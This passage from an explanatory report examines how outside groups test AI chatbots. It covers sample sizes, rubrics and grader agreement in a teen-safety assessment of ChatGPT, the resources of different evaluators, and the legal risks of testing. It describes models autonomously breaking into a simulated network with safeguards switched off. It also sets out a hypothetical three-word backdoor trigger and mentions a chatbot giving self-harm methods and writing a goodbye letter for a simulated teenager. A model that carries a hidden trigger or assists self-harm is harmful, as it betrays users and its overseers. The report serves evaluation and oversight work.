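Repeating each prompt more often would barely help, because with 60 prompts and the same correlation, the effective sample cannot exceed 60 / 0.5, or 120. Spreading the same 1,200 answers over 120 prompts would raise the effective sample to about 218 and cut the margin of error to between 6 and 7 points. A group with a limited budget should therefore usually write more prompts and repeat each one less, unless it wants to know how consistent the chatbot is on a particular question.

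These margins also assume that the prompts are a random sample of the messages that matter, but testers write prompts by hand and tend to favor ones they expect to cause trouble. No formula corrects for that, so readers have to look at the prompts, or at least at a description of how the group chose them.

### Grading the answers

A rubric is a set of rules for turning a reply into a score. The institute's testers recorded whether each reply named a crisis hotline, referred the teenager to a specific professional, pointed to a general medical resource, or encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult. These are the results for the 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource:

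| Content of ChatGPT's reply | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| General medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, comes from the 74 percent figure. The rubric counted a reply as a miss if it urged a girl to tell her mother at once but mentioned no hotline or medical help. If talking to a trusted adult had counted as a referral, ChatGPT would have missed at most 6 percent. The stricter rule makes sense because some teenagers, like the 14-year-old persona, live with the adult who is hurting them. But a parent who reads "missed more than one in four" would probably not guess that in most of those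 cases ChatGPT still told the teenager to talk to an adult.

The grade also depends on the pass mark, which here is 95 percent for clear disclosures of a crisis. The Youth AI Safety Institute writes, "We do not require perfection from AI", but favors vigilance over precision when a miss could be fatal. ChatGPT fell below 95 percent on suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and the reinforcement of delusional beliefs, which are three of the five harms the institute treats as most severe. On suicide and self-harm, 88 percent of replies included some resource, both before and after the launch.

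A product that falls below the threshold on any of these harms gets an "Unacceptable" child safety score from the institute. The institute doesn't average results for the overall rating either, because it doesn't want good performance on homework to cancel out failures in a crisis. In its published table, a severe harm gets a "High" risk level even if it is "unlikely", and "Unacceptable" if it is any more frequent. Staff and advisors can still use their judgment, but these strict ratings are the default.

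This explains how ChatGPT could get the worst rating while passing many of the tests. The rating alone does not show what it did well. It refused every romantic or sexual role-play the testers proposed. It generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restrictive eating, and the clinicians who reviewed its crisis replies found much of the content sound. In one series of messages about an eating disorder, it recognized signs of physical danger and repeatedly told the teenager to see a pediatrician. It named a hotline in 58 percent of its replies on substance use after the launch, up from 4 percent.

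Two graders can apply the same rubric and still disagree, so a tester should have at least two people score the same replies separately. The raw rate of agreement can mislead because graders sometimes agree by chance. If two graders each marked 10 percent of replies harmful at random, they would still agree on 82 percent of replies (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance. If the graders actually agreed on 90 percent of replies, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is only moderate agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect.

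The institute did not calculate agreement between graders and listed this among its limitations. At least three experts reviewed each prompt's replies for quality, so it should have had much of the data it needed. The omission hardly matters for the hotline figures, because a reply either names a hotline or doesn't. It matters more for the finding that ChatGPT "still talks like a friend". The institute objected to phrases like "I understand" and "I'm glad you told me", which one psychologist might call false intimacy and another ordinary politeness. Graders could also disagree about what counts as "harmful" in *Safety Not Found*. Without the grading rules, readers can't tell whether the 41 percent consists of dangerous instructions, clumsy sympathy or a mixture.

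### Comparing before and after

A failure rate is more informative when compared with a baseline. The institute tested teenagers' accounts from July 13 to August 17, just before the launch, and ran the same prompts on similar accounts from August 25 to September 28. It sent more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half in each period. Using the same prompts removes one source of error, a difference in difficulty between the two tests.

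Several changes were too large to attribute to chance. The share of crisis replies that ended with a question fell from 28 percent to 2 percent. Many of the earlier questions had been safety checks, such as asking whether the teenager felt faint. Replies became about half as long, but on a matched set of prompts their average reading level rose from eighth grade to nearly tenth.

The overall decline in referrals is much less certain. A fall from 77 to 74 percent of 201 prompts is about six replies. If the two sets of replies were independent samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 points. Using the same prompts both times probably narrows that margin, by an amount that depends on how many replies changed in each direction. The data support the claim that ChatGPT missed about a quarter of warranted referrals after the launch (give or take 6 points), but not that it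 missed more than before. The 10-point fall in hotline referrals is somewhat more certain.

That average also combines large changes in opposite directions. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63 percent to 3 percent for depression but rose by 54 points for substance use. The average therefore depends on how many prompts the testers wrote about each subject. In a test with only these two subjects and equal numbers of prompts on each, the share would have fallen from about 34 to 31 percent. With twice as many prompts about substance use as about depression, it would have risen from about 24 to 40 percent.

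This may explain part of OpenAI's reply. The company told Fried that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the same period. Both sides could be right, because real teenagers don't raise subjects in the proportions that psychiatrists chose for a test. The increase could also come from more teenagers using ChatGPT, or from messages that the app displays outside the chatbot's reply. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing rates for each subject.

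A control group would have helped separate the effect of the teen mode from the effect of a change in the underlying model. Suppose the testers had sent the same prompts from adult accounts in both periods, and hotline referrals had fallen by 10 points on teenagers' accounts and 8 points on adults'. Most of the decline would then have been unrelated to the teen mode. Economists call this comparison a difference-in-differences design. It requires more accounts and prompts but no special access.

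Launch dates can be misleading too. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on August 18 but did not switch them on until September 10, more than two weeks into the second testing period. A tester who discussed disordered eating on September 1 and received no alert would have been testing a feature that was not yet on. The institute gives dates for both testing periods and many of its screenshots, and lists the account types and settings. It also says that it left out some features, including voice mode and group chats, and that all its accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area.

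### The dispute over parental alerts

OpenAI objected most strongly to the test of parental alerts, which are supposed to tell a parent when a teenager's conversations suggest serious danger. The institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Testers then held conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour, all with explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent account ever received an alert, although OpenAI's stated target is to send one within an hour.

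OpenAI replied that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. It told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that "the bulk of their testing" may have ended before the controls were active. The institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Its director, Tom Siegel, said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that "several" produced no alerts even after the activation period.

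Much of the argument depends on how many accounts "several" means. If all 13 accounts had been ready to send alerts and none did, the true alert rate would probably be below 21 percent, since at that rate 13 failures in a row would happen only one time in 20. If only four had been ready, the rate could be as high as 53 percent. The institute stood by its interpretation, but it could have answered the objection by linking some new accounts, waiting a day, and repeating the conversations.

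It also had evidence that the linking delay does not explain, from accounts it had used for weeks. Before the launch, one such account produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, another produced one alert about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of testing on that subject. These two alerts followed 251 prompts that called for a crisis resource, but it would be wrong to count the other 249 as failures, because a parent doesn't need a separate alert for every prompt.

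The institute's data cannot establish its conclusion that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is. The accounts that produced alerts had longer histories, but they had also been linked to parents for longer, and the accounts behind the post-launch alerts were on a paid tier while the new ones were free. To isolate the effect of history, the testers would need accounts of the same type and age that differed only in what the teenager had talked about before.

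The test was still useful to parents because it showed that a parent who links accounts when a child seems to be in trouble may get no warning that night. OpenAI updated its help center to mention the delay only after it reviewed the institute's draft. *Safety Not Found* also reported that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases, which would be useful confirmation if the group waited long enough after linking its accounts.

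### What a failure rate does not show

The 41 percent in *Safety Not Found* is the share of harmful answers to the prompts the group wrote. It is not the share of children using ChatGPT who receive harmful answers, or the share of ChatGPT's answers to children that are harmful. Estimating how often real users encounter the harm would also require knowing how often they send such messages, and only the company has that information.

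OpenAI has released some of it. *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that share for more than 800 million weekly users, which comes to about 1.2 million people a week. If the same share applied to a million teenagers, 1,500 of them would express suicidal thoughts in a week. If ChatGPT left out any crisis resource 12 percent of the time, as it did on the institute's prompts about suicide and self-harm, 180 of those teenagers would get no referral. They would matter even though they are less than one in 5,000 of all the teenagers. The true number could be much higher or lower, because teenagers may differ from other users and may write less explicitly than the testers did.

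Figures on ordinary use need the same care. In October 2026, OpenAI said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2 percent use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The institute's testers held three-hour sessions of nearly 400 prompts, spread over several chats, and saw no reminder to take a break. Most teenagers will never use the chatbot like that, but the reminders are meant for those who do, and 2 percent of a million teenagers would be 20,000.

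The 82 percent figure instead measures how the safeguards hold up against a child who tries to get around them. If one child in ten did so, and the others got harmful answers at the basic rate, the combined rate for these prompts would be about 45 percent. Publishing only the higher rate makes a product look worse than it is for most users, but leaving it out ignores what teenagers do when a website refuses them something.

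Rates from different tests are not comparable unless the prompts and grading match. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 53 percent of answers harmful in 2025 and 41 percent in 2026, but the drop is not evidence of improvement if the Center changed the questions. Companies also choose difficult prompts. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* quotes OpenAI's estimate that its models stayed over 95 percent reliable in long conversations, in scenarios it selected as likely to cause failures. Comparing that figure with either nonprofit's would not show who is right.

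The nonprofits appear to disagree about the worst harms. The institute wrote that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in its tests. A few weeks later, the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that ChatGPT had recommended ways to self-harm and had written a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old. The two groups may have used different prompts, accounts or versions of the product, or defined "facilitate" differently. But if the center's transcripts are genuine, they show that the failure is possible, and the institute's result shows only that its own prompts did not trigger it. Even 400 prompts without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 1 percent.

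### When one failure is enough

The Center for Countering Digital Hate defends its approach by saying, "The stakes are too high for safeguards to fail even once." On this view, if a chatbot has written a suicide note for a child, the company should fix the problem whether it happens in 41 percent of tests or in 1 percent, so the margin of error is unimportant.

The defence is sound when the company has claimed that something will never happen, because a single counterexample refutes that claim. It is also sound when the answer is so dangerous that giving it to even one child would be a grave harm. Very rare failures also add up at ChatGPT's scale. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 relevant conversations would occur ten times in a million.

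Other people must be able to confirm that the failure happened, and an ordinary user must be able to encounter it. *Fake Friend* did fairly well on the first condition. According to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT usually gave warnings but then provided detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. Whether an ordinary user could get the same answers depends on how much effort and skill the testers needed. A failure that takes an expert two days to produce is a weaker reason to keep teenagers off a product than one a 13-year-old could come across within minutes.

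A single example is much less useful when the failure is an omission. A parent can learn very little from one reply without a hotline number, since the chatbot may have included the number in 99 other replies, or told the teenager to call a doctor instead. The institute's main findings about crisis support concern omissions, so it needed rates, a threshold and a reasonable number of prompts.

One failure also cannot show that a product is worse than another, or worse than it was last year. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, a tester who collects 1,200 independent answers has about a 70 percent chance of finding at least one harmful answer. With enough testing, almost any chatbot will fail at least once, including one far safer than its competitors. A school choosing between two chatbots needs to know how often each one fails on the same prompts.

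## What each kind of evaluator has the means to test

A small charity could easily start comparing how two chatbots respond to the same prompts, which takes a few accounts and a patient tester. Very few organizations could test whether a model can break into a well-secured company network, because that requires an imitation network, specialists to build it, and a version of the model that will not refuse to attack.

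### Owned and borrowed capacity

An evaluator's capacity depends on people, money, computing power, knowledge of the field where the harm occurs, and being able to continue long enough to retest the product when it changes. A shortage of one can waste the rest. Without a psychiatrist's advice, even excellent engineers may not know which messages from a teenager call for a crisis line. A team whose grant ends before a new model is released cannot test that model.

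An evaluator owns its capacity if nobody else can take it away during the work, and borrows it if it depends on the goodwill of a provider, a partner or the company under test. The evaluation nonprofit METR has both kinds of capacity. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" (units of text that those companies normally charge for).

Borrowing matters less when the evaluator could replace what it borrowed. If a test used a billion tokens at $10 per million, METR could buy them for $10,000. But it can get access to an unreleased model only if the company agrees to provide it.

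### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has more capacity than almost any other evaluator. It lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. The British science department, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, enough to maintain its current operations. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) then announced another £120 million without stating a period. If spread over the three financial years from April 2027, this would raise the institute's funding to about £100 million a year.

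AISI's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement from August 2026, describes the institute as the "largest and best-funded team" of its kind in the world. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry on a charity-data site, lists METR's 2025 operating budget as around $8.2 million, while GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* lists annual revenue of $14 million for an unstated year. AISI's £66 million is about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, or six to ten times as much.

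AISI used some of that money to build Zero Energy, a simulated company network that a model has to break into. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

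AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that both successful models had their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not describe what members of the public can do with them. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The test shows that the models can compromise a fairly secure network without human help, but it does not show that they would get past an active security team.

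Computing was a small part of the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so a dozen such runs would cost about $2,000. If four people had worked on the network for the full five months at £7,000 a month each, their pay alone would have been £140,000. A rival evaluator could perhaps raise the money, but it would also need the specialists, advice from a national cyber agency, and access to an unreleased model without its safeguards.

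A civil society group that paid to build a simulated network for testing models would soon have to pay for a harder one. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network. The institute built harder simulations, and OpenAI's models solved the hardest on first use. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Once every leading model can solve a test, it no longer distinguishes between them. An institute with several years of funding can keep building replacements, but a group that relies on one grant at a time would find that hard.

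AISI's research concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks, AI systems that evade control, and the use of AI to sway people's views. It does not test everything that matters to the public, and a parent choosing a homework chatbot would find little help there. Other evaluators can still use the testing software it publishes, such as Inspect, and the institute has more than £15 million to give in grants.

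### Academic labs

University researchers are usually best at designing tests that others can examine and rerun. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, the November 2026 study of evaluation in Africa, includes several good examples. Human translators put three tests into 17 languages for IrokoBench, a benchmark led by the African research community Masakhane. The related AfroBench combined 22 datasets in 64 languages, and its team made a smaller version that others could run cheaply.

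Such work can depend on several sources of support, which tend to be short-lived. IrokoBench drew on five, including computing credits from Oracle and OpenAI's program for outside researchers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found that none of the access programs behind its African projects offered long-term access with automatic renewal. Amazon's research credits, for example, last 12 months, and researchers must then compete for them again.

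Academic labs are better placed to invent a test of a chatbot than to repeat it after every update. Universities rely heavily on doctoral students, and when those students graduate, there may be nobody left to maintain what they built. Peer review often takes months, by which time the company may have replaced the product. Researchers can avoid much of this delay by posting their papers before review, but they still advance their careers more by developing new methods than by rerunning old ones.

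### Advocacy groups

An advocacy group may hear about a harm from families, teachers or patients long before any benchmark measures it. It can also test a consumer product cheaply, with almost all of the expense going to labor. If sending a prompt and saving the reply takes three minutes, the 4,000 prompts that the Youth AI Safety Institute used on ChatGPT for Teens would take 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's time. If three clinicians each reviewed 1,000 of the replies at two minutes per reply, they would add another 100 hours.

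Advocacy groups tend to have few engineers, however, which limits what they can learn. For example, running matched adult and teenage accounts through every update is tedious by hand and much easier with custom software. These groups also don't always have the domain knowledge that people associate with them. A group that knows which children are getting hurt may still need a clinician to say what a good reply would have been. Common Sense Media worked with psychiatrists at Stanford on its tests of therapy apps.

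### Commercial auditors

Most AI auditing firms do not yet benefit from scale, though in principle they should be able to spread the cost of staff and software over many clients. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay based on interviews with people in the industry, found that each job starts from scratch and that no two firms' results can be compared. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that, "a hundred percent of the time", she helps her clients define what good performance means. Shea Brown of the auditing firm BABL AI added that clients cannot easily tell which auditors are competent.

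Routine testing does exist in narrow specialties. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on the firm's own cyber tests. In one set of simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 94 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy. The older model's overall score on the simulated attacks was already so high that it left little room to measure progress, which is a good argument for paying for harder tests.

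The evaluators also reached different conclusions about defenses. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", but AISI watched it take over a network that followed many recommended practices. The conclusions may differ only because the two evaluators set up their targets differently. It is therefore useful to have both a firm and a government institute do even advanced cyber testing.

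For advocacy groups and firms, the scale of recent evaluations is a better guide to testing capacity than financial accounts. An advocacy group's budget also pays for campaigns, and a firm's revenue may come mostly from other services.

| Kind | Example | Means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | AISI | More than 100 technical staff; £66 million a year | Little attention to everyday consumer products |
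| Evaluation nonprofit | METR | About $8.2 million budget in 2025; free tokens | Hiring, and reliance on companies for some access |
| Academic lab | IrokoBench team | Five short-term sources of money and computing | Continuity |
| Advocacy group | Youth AI Safety Institute | More than 4,000 prompts in one assessment; outside clinicians | Engineering |
| Commercial auditor | Irregular | Its own set of reusable cyber tests | Few shared standards outside narrow specialties |

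### Designing a test without being able to run it

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examines what happens when evaluators have the skill to design a test but not the resources to run it. Its framework is called PAAI, for Power, Access, Adequacy and Independence. Power covers authority over the test (design authority) and over the resources behind it (infrastructure authority). The researchers screened more than 200 sources on African evaluation projects and kept 12. Three of the researchers coded every project separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

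| Control over the evaluation | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders controlled design and infrastructure | Multilingual joint test; a Georgia Tech study of medical AI; a Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound | None in the joint test; not assessed in the others |
| Africans shared in the design; outsiders controlled infrastructure | Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents | Minimal |
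| Africans led the design; outsiders controlled infrastructure | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| Africans led the design and partly controlled infrastructure | Lelapa AI | Partial |
| Africans controlled both | Sunbird AI, SAfriSenti | High |
| Africans led work that ran no models | A critique of a medical benchmark; a review of AI in universities | Over their own analysis only |

The two projects with high independence were inexpensive. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organization, studied how much recorded speech a system needs to learn to recognize Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. It used about 20 hours of high-end processor time, which would cost around $60 at a rental price of $3 an hour. A grant from the Hewlett Foundation covered the cost. The South African universities behind SAfriSenti had no dedicated funding. They assembled more than 115,000 tweets in five languages, and volunteers helped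 label them.

In the Barcelona study, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans, but researchers in Spain designed the study and did the analysis. They used a single consumer-grade graphics card, so hardware was not the obstacle here either. The African sites lacked a combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority.

Sunbird and SAfriSenti worked with models they had trained or adapted themselves, while Uhura's team tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' online services, using free credits from OpenAI. More computers would not have given that team control over Claude. An evaluator of commercial chatbots can hardly ever have full infrastructure authority by the study's standard, because the company can change the product or close the account.

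The researchers acknowledge that their definitions partly produce the pattern in the table. They count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so a team that doesn't control its resources could hardly score high. They still regard the limited independence of projects with only design authority as a documented pattern, though not a statistical result.

The study's coding also appears inconsistent with its stated rule, which counts a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts and credits from a provider as partial control. Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench all used such credits but are coded as wholly dependent on outsiders. If the rule put them in the same category as Lelapa AI, the only projects left with design authority alone would be the two that ran no models. Full control would still be associated with high independence, but there would be less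 evidence about design authority by itself.

To see whether poverty alone explains the pattern, the researchers also coded 29 roles that ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes played in three joint tests. The report on the November 2024 pilot names only its leaders, which leaves seven of those roles blank. Institutes ran models in 13 of the other 22. Singapore and the United Kingdom helped lead all three tests and ran models in each. The reports record no model runs by Canada or Kenya, and Canada is rich, so national income cannot be the whole explanation.

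Kenya's role in test design grew. In February 2025, its staff annotated answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis. By July, they were building ten tasks of their own for the joint test of AI agents. Kenya was one of four institutes that contributed substantially to the design of that test without leading it, and the only one of the four with no record of running a model. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own tools.

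The automated scorers in that exercise disagreed with human reviewers between 15 and 41 percent of the time, depending on the scoring model, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili but did not control the scorers. The researchers caution that the division of work may not have caused the errors, that Kenya may have chosen its role, and that the reports may omit some of its work.

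Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no publicly documented computing of its own. It is the same kind of evaluator as AISI but has far less capacity. The study recommends that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. This seems sensible for any institute that wants to keep testing after the exercise ends, though one that only wants to contribute its language skills may not need it.

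### Whether civil society can keep up

If a national institute can end up without the means to run its own tests, nonprofits would seem to have little hope of keeping up with the most advanced models. The pessimistic argument goes like this:

1. New models gain dangerous abilities quickly, so existing tests soon become too easy.
2. Harder tests require scarce specialists, months of work and special access.
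3. AI companies can outbid nonprofits for the specialists.
4. Civil society therefore cannot keep up.

Zero Energy supports the first two steps. For the third, METR's founder wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that hiring excellent researchers and engineers was METR's "central constraint", and that fundraising limited hiring because of "the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering".

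The conclusion is still too strong, because METR is a civil society organization and tests advanced models. The argument does show that few nonprofits can do this work, and that they need to choose their subjects carefully. Pooling resources would help, since ten advocacy groups that cannot each afford an engineer could probably afford two between them. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting and consortia where no single auditor has all the expertise it needs.

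Defenders of civil society reply that finding many of the harms from deployed products takes domain knowledge rather than a large computing budget. Chowdhury told Fathom that marketing the same product to under-18s instead of adults "will completely change the game". Kenyan researchers needed only public documents to find that HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical AI, neglected tropical diseases and built in Western clinical assumptions. But they did not run the alternative they proposed, so their work revealed a weakness in the test without measuring how well any chatbot advises a patient with malaria.

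The two sides are mostly talking about different tests. The pessimists are right about tests of the most a model could do in expert hands, such as breaking into networks or helping to make biological weapons. If a charity can't get a model to hack a network, the model may be incapable of it or the charity may lack the skill to make it do so, so a negative result is reassuring only if the tester is highly skilled.

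Civil society organizations can test what a product does to its ordinary users, as their defenders argue. To learn whether a chatbot refers a suicidal teenager to a hotline, whether parental alerts arrive, or whether health advice in Kiswahili makes sense, testers should use the product much as its users do. Great technical skill could make such a test less realistic. Clinicians and native speakers contribute more to these tests than additional computing power would.

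Some tests fit neither description. AI agents that book travel or process insurance claims are consumer products, but a tester has to follow a whole chain of decisions. Brown calls agents "the hardest things to evaluate and to test" because they can encounter so many situations. As ordinary chatbots take on more of this work, advocacy groups will need more engineering than they do now. Long-term effects, such as whether students who use a chatbot for years become worse at thinking for themselves, are difficult to test because measuring them would take hundreds of willing participants and years of steady funding.

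### Whether AI makes testing cheaper

AI tools already reduce the labor in many of these tests. METR uses its free tokens for engineering and research as well as for evaluations. An advocacy group could have one model write variations on its prompts and another grade the replies. If the product allows automated use, software could do most of the prompt-sending that took 200 hours in the earlier example. If the three clinicians checked 200 replies instead of grading 1,000, their time would fall from 100 hours to 20.

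Civil society groups could not safely rely on an AI grader without checking its work. Suppose 10 percent of a chatbot's replies are harmful, and the grader misjudges 15 percent of harmful replies and 15 percent of harmless ones. It will label 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 22 percent of replies harmful, more than twice the true figure. If people also graded a random sample, the group could estimate the grader's error rates and correct the total. The joint tests suggest that this checking matters most in languages the grader handles badly, where a group may also have the most trouble finding reviewers.

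AI saves less money on frontier tests than on product tests. It can help write the software for a simulated network, but it cannot give an evaluator access to an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and better models also make old tests obsolete sooner. The cost of advocacy groups' product tests has probably fallen a good deal, since sending prompts and sorting replies took so much of the time. A group that grades a company's chatbot with the same company's model depends on the company it is judging for its capacity to test. It can avoid this by using a model it can download and run on its own computers, as long as it checks that model's grading too.

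## Testing without the developer's permission

In *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, Torney (2025) told the US Senate that the organization's tests of AI products "technically violate" the terms of service of virtually every major platform it evaluates. The companies may never enforce these terms, but they can close a tester's accounts at any time, and they decide how much of the system outsiders can see.

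### Levels of access

Testers with black-box access use ordinary accounts or an API, and some APIs also return the probability of each word in a reply. Usage logs record what real people wrote and what they received. Model internals are the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the calculations behind each reply. For a chatbot that is supposed to give suicidal teenagers a hotline number, each level answers a different question:

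| Access | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Does a teenager who writes about suicide see the number? |
| API | How often does the model leave the number out, and which wordings make that more likely? |
| Usage logs | How many real teenagers got no number last month? |
| Model internals | Does the model detect signs of danger that its reply ignores? |

Deeper access does not replace an ordinary account, since even the weights would not show whether an alert reaches a parent's phone.

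Torney asked for information including how often filters miss dangerous material or block harmless material, how accurately companies estimate users' ages, and how often users heed a warning. Much of what he asked for is in usage logs, and a company could publish these figures without letting anyone examine its model. Common Sense Media invites companies to disclose such information for every assessment but often receives nothing.

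Users can supply some of the missing data by exporting their chat histories or installing a browser extension that copies what a platform shows them. Volunteers are not a random sample of users, but their records show real use, which tests with invented personas cannot.

### When black-box testing falls short

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need to look inside a system as well as query it. A tester can try only a tiny share of the messages people might send, and without knowing how the system produces its answers, cannot be sure that untried messages would get similar answers. *Addressing the regulatory gap* drew on this argument in calling for European law to give researchers and civil society access to models and data.

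Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave whenever a message contains a particular sequence of three words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion such sequences, and a tester who tried a million a day would need about 2,700 years to try them all. With access to the model's internals, the tester could calculate which small changes to a message make the bad behavior more likely, and use that to guide the search. The tester could also retrain a copy of the model to see whether it still has an ability that it normally refuses to use. Neither method is certain to work, but both can find failures that ordinary prompting would probably miss.

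This is a strong argument against declaring a model safe on the basis of black-box tests, but a much weaker one against findings of harm, which a genuine transcript can prove. Black-box tests can also show unequal treatment. If a lender's chatbot consistently quotes higher rates to applicants with African American names than to other applicants with otherwise identical applications, the applicants quoted higher rates are worse off whatever the cause. Evaluators can establish that the problem exists without access to the model's internals, though the internals might help the lender fix it.

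### Contracts, bans and hacking laws

In answers to the Senate, Torney listed the clauses that testers might breach. OpenAI's policies prohibited "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards. Meta's AI terms forbade users to override safety or privacy filters. Character.AI prohibited misrepresenting an affiliation and evading technological measures, both of which Torney considers necessary for posing as a teenager. Google prohibited "misleading activities", which could include using test personas. OpenAI's consumer terms have also barred users from extracting output automatically, so a group that scripted its prompts to save labor could breach those terms too.

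Read literally, OpenAI's policy would stop anyone without an invitation from measuring how well ChatGPT's safeguards work when a child tries to get around them. Yet Torney listed OpenAI among the most cooperative companies, along with Google, Anthropic, Snap and Khan Academy, and listed Meta and Character.AI among the least. The written terms are therefore a poor guide to how a company treats a well-known nonprofit, though a small group with no contacts at the company has little else to go on.

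Closing an account is the easiest way for a company to stop a test, because the company doesn't have to go to court. If OpenAI had banned the Youth AI Safety Institute's accounts in late August 2026, the institute could not have compared its results from before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens with results from after it. The AI researcher Shayne Longpre said in the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* that researchers had lost accounts at many companies. Some also feared that breaking the rules would keep them from getting jobs there in the future.

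Lawsuits are slower and harder to win. To recover much for breach of contract, a company usually has to show that the breach caused a loss, and a few thousand prompts cost it very little. Hacking laws carry heavier penalties. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access to a computer "without authorization", and researchers long worried that breaking a website's terms would count. In 2020, a federal judge ruled that researchers who planned to create fake profiles to test hiring websites for discrimination would not violate the act merely by breaking the sites' terms. The Supreme Court read another part of the act narrowly in 2021.

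The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the act. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen of the security company HackerOne warns that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". But the department also said that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites did not by itself justify federal charges. American prosecutors therefore seem unlikely to charge someone for posing as a teenager to a chatbot, but testers in other countries may face different laws.

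A newer question for testers who use AI agents is who legally accesses a website when an agent visits it. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's AI tool from buying things on Amazon for its users. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, explains that under this reading a person does the accessing, but it is hard to determine which person. A nonprofit that sends an agent to test a website could be considered the one accessing it.

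### Facebook, X and the US government

In 2021, Facebook obstructed two outside studies without suing anyone. One was by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, which had about 1,500 volunteers install a browser extension that copied the posts Instagram showed them. Early results suggested that Instagram favored pictures showing more bare skin. In May, Facebook, which owned Instagram, told the group that the project broke its terms and endangered users' privacy, and spoke of a "more formal engagement" if they could not resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue and closed the project in July. Facebook denied making such a threat.

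New York University's Ad Observatory used a similar extension to collect the political ads that volunteers saw on Facebook. In October 2020, Facebook demanded that the researchers stop. In August 2021, it disabled their accounts, which also cut them off from its tools for studying ads. Facebook cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Two days later, a senior official at the agency wrote to Facebook that the order did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

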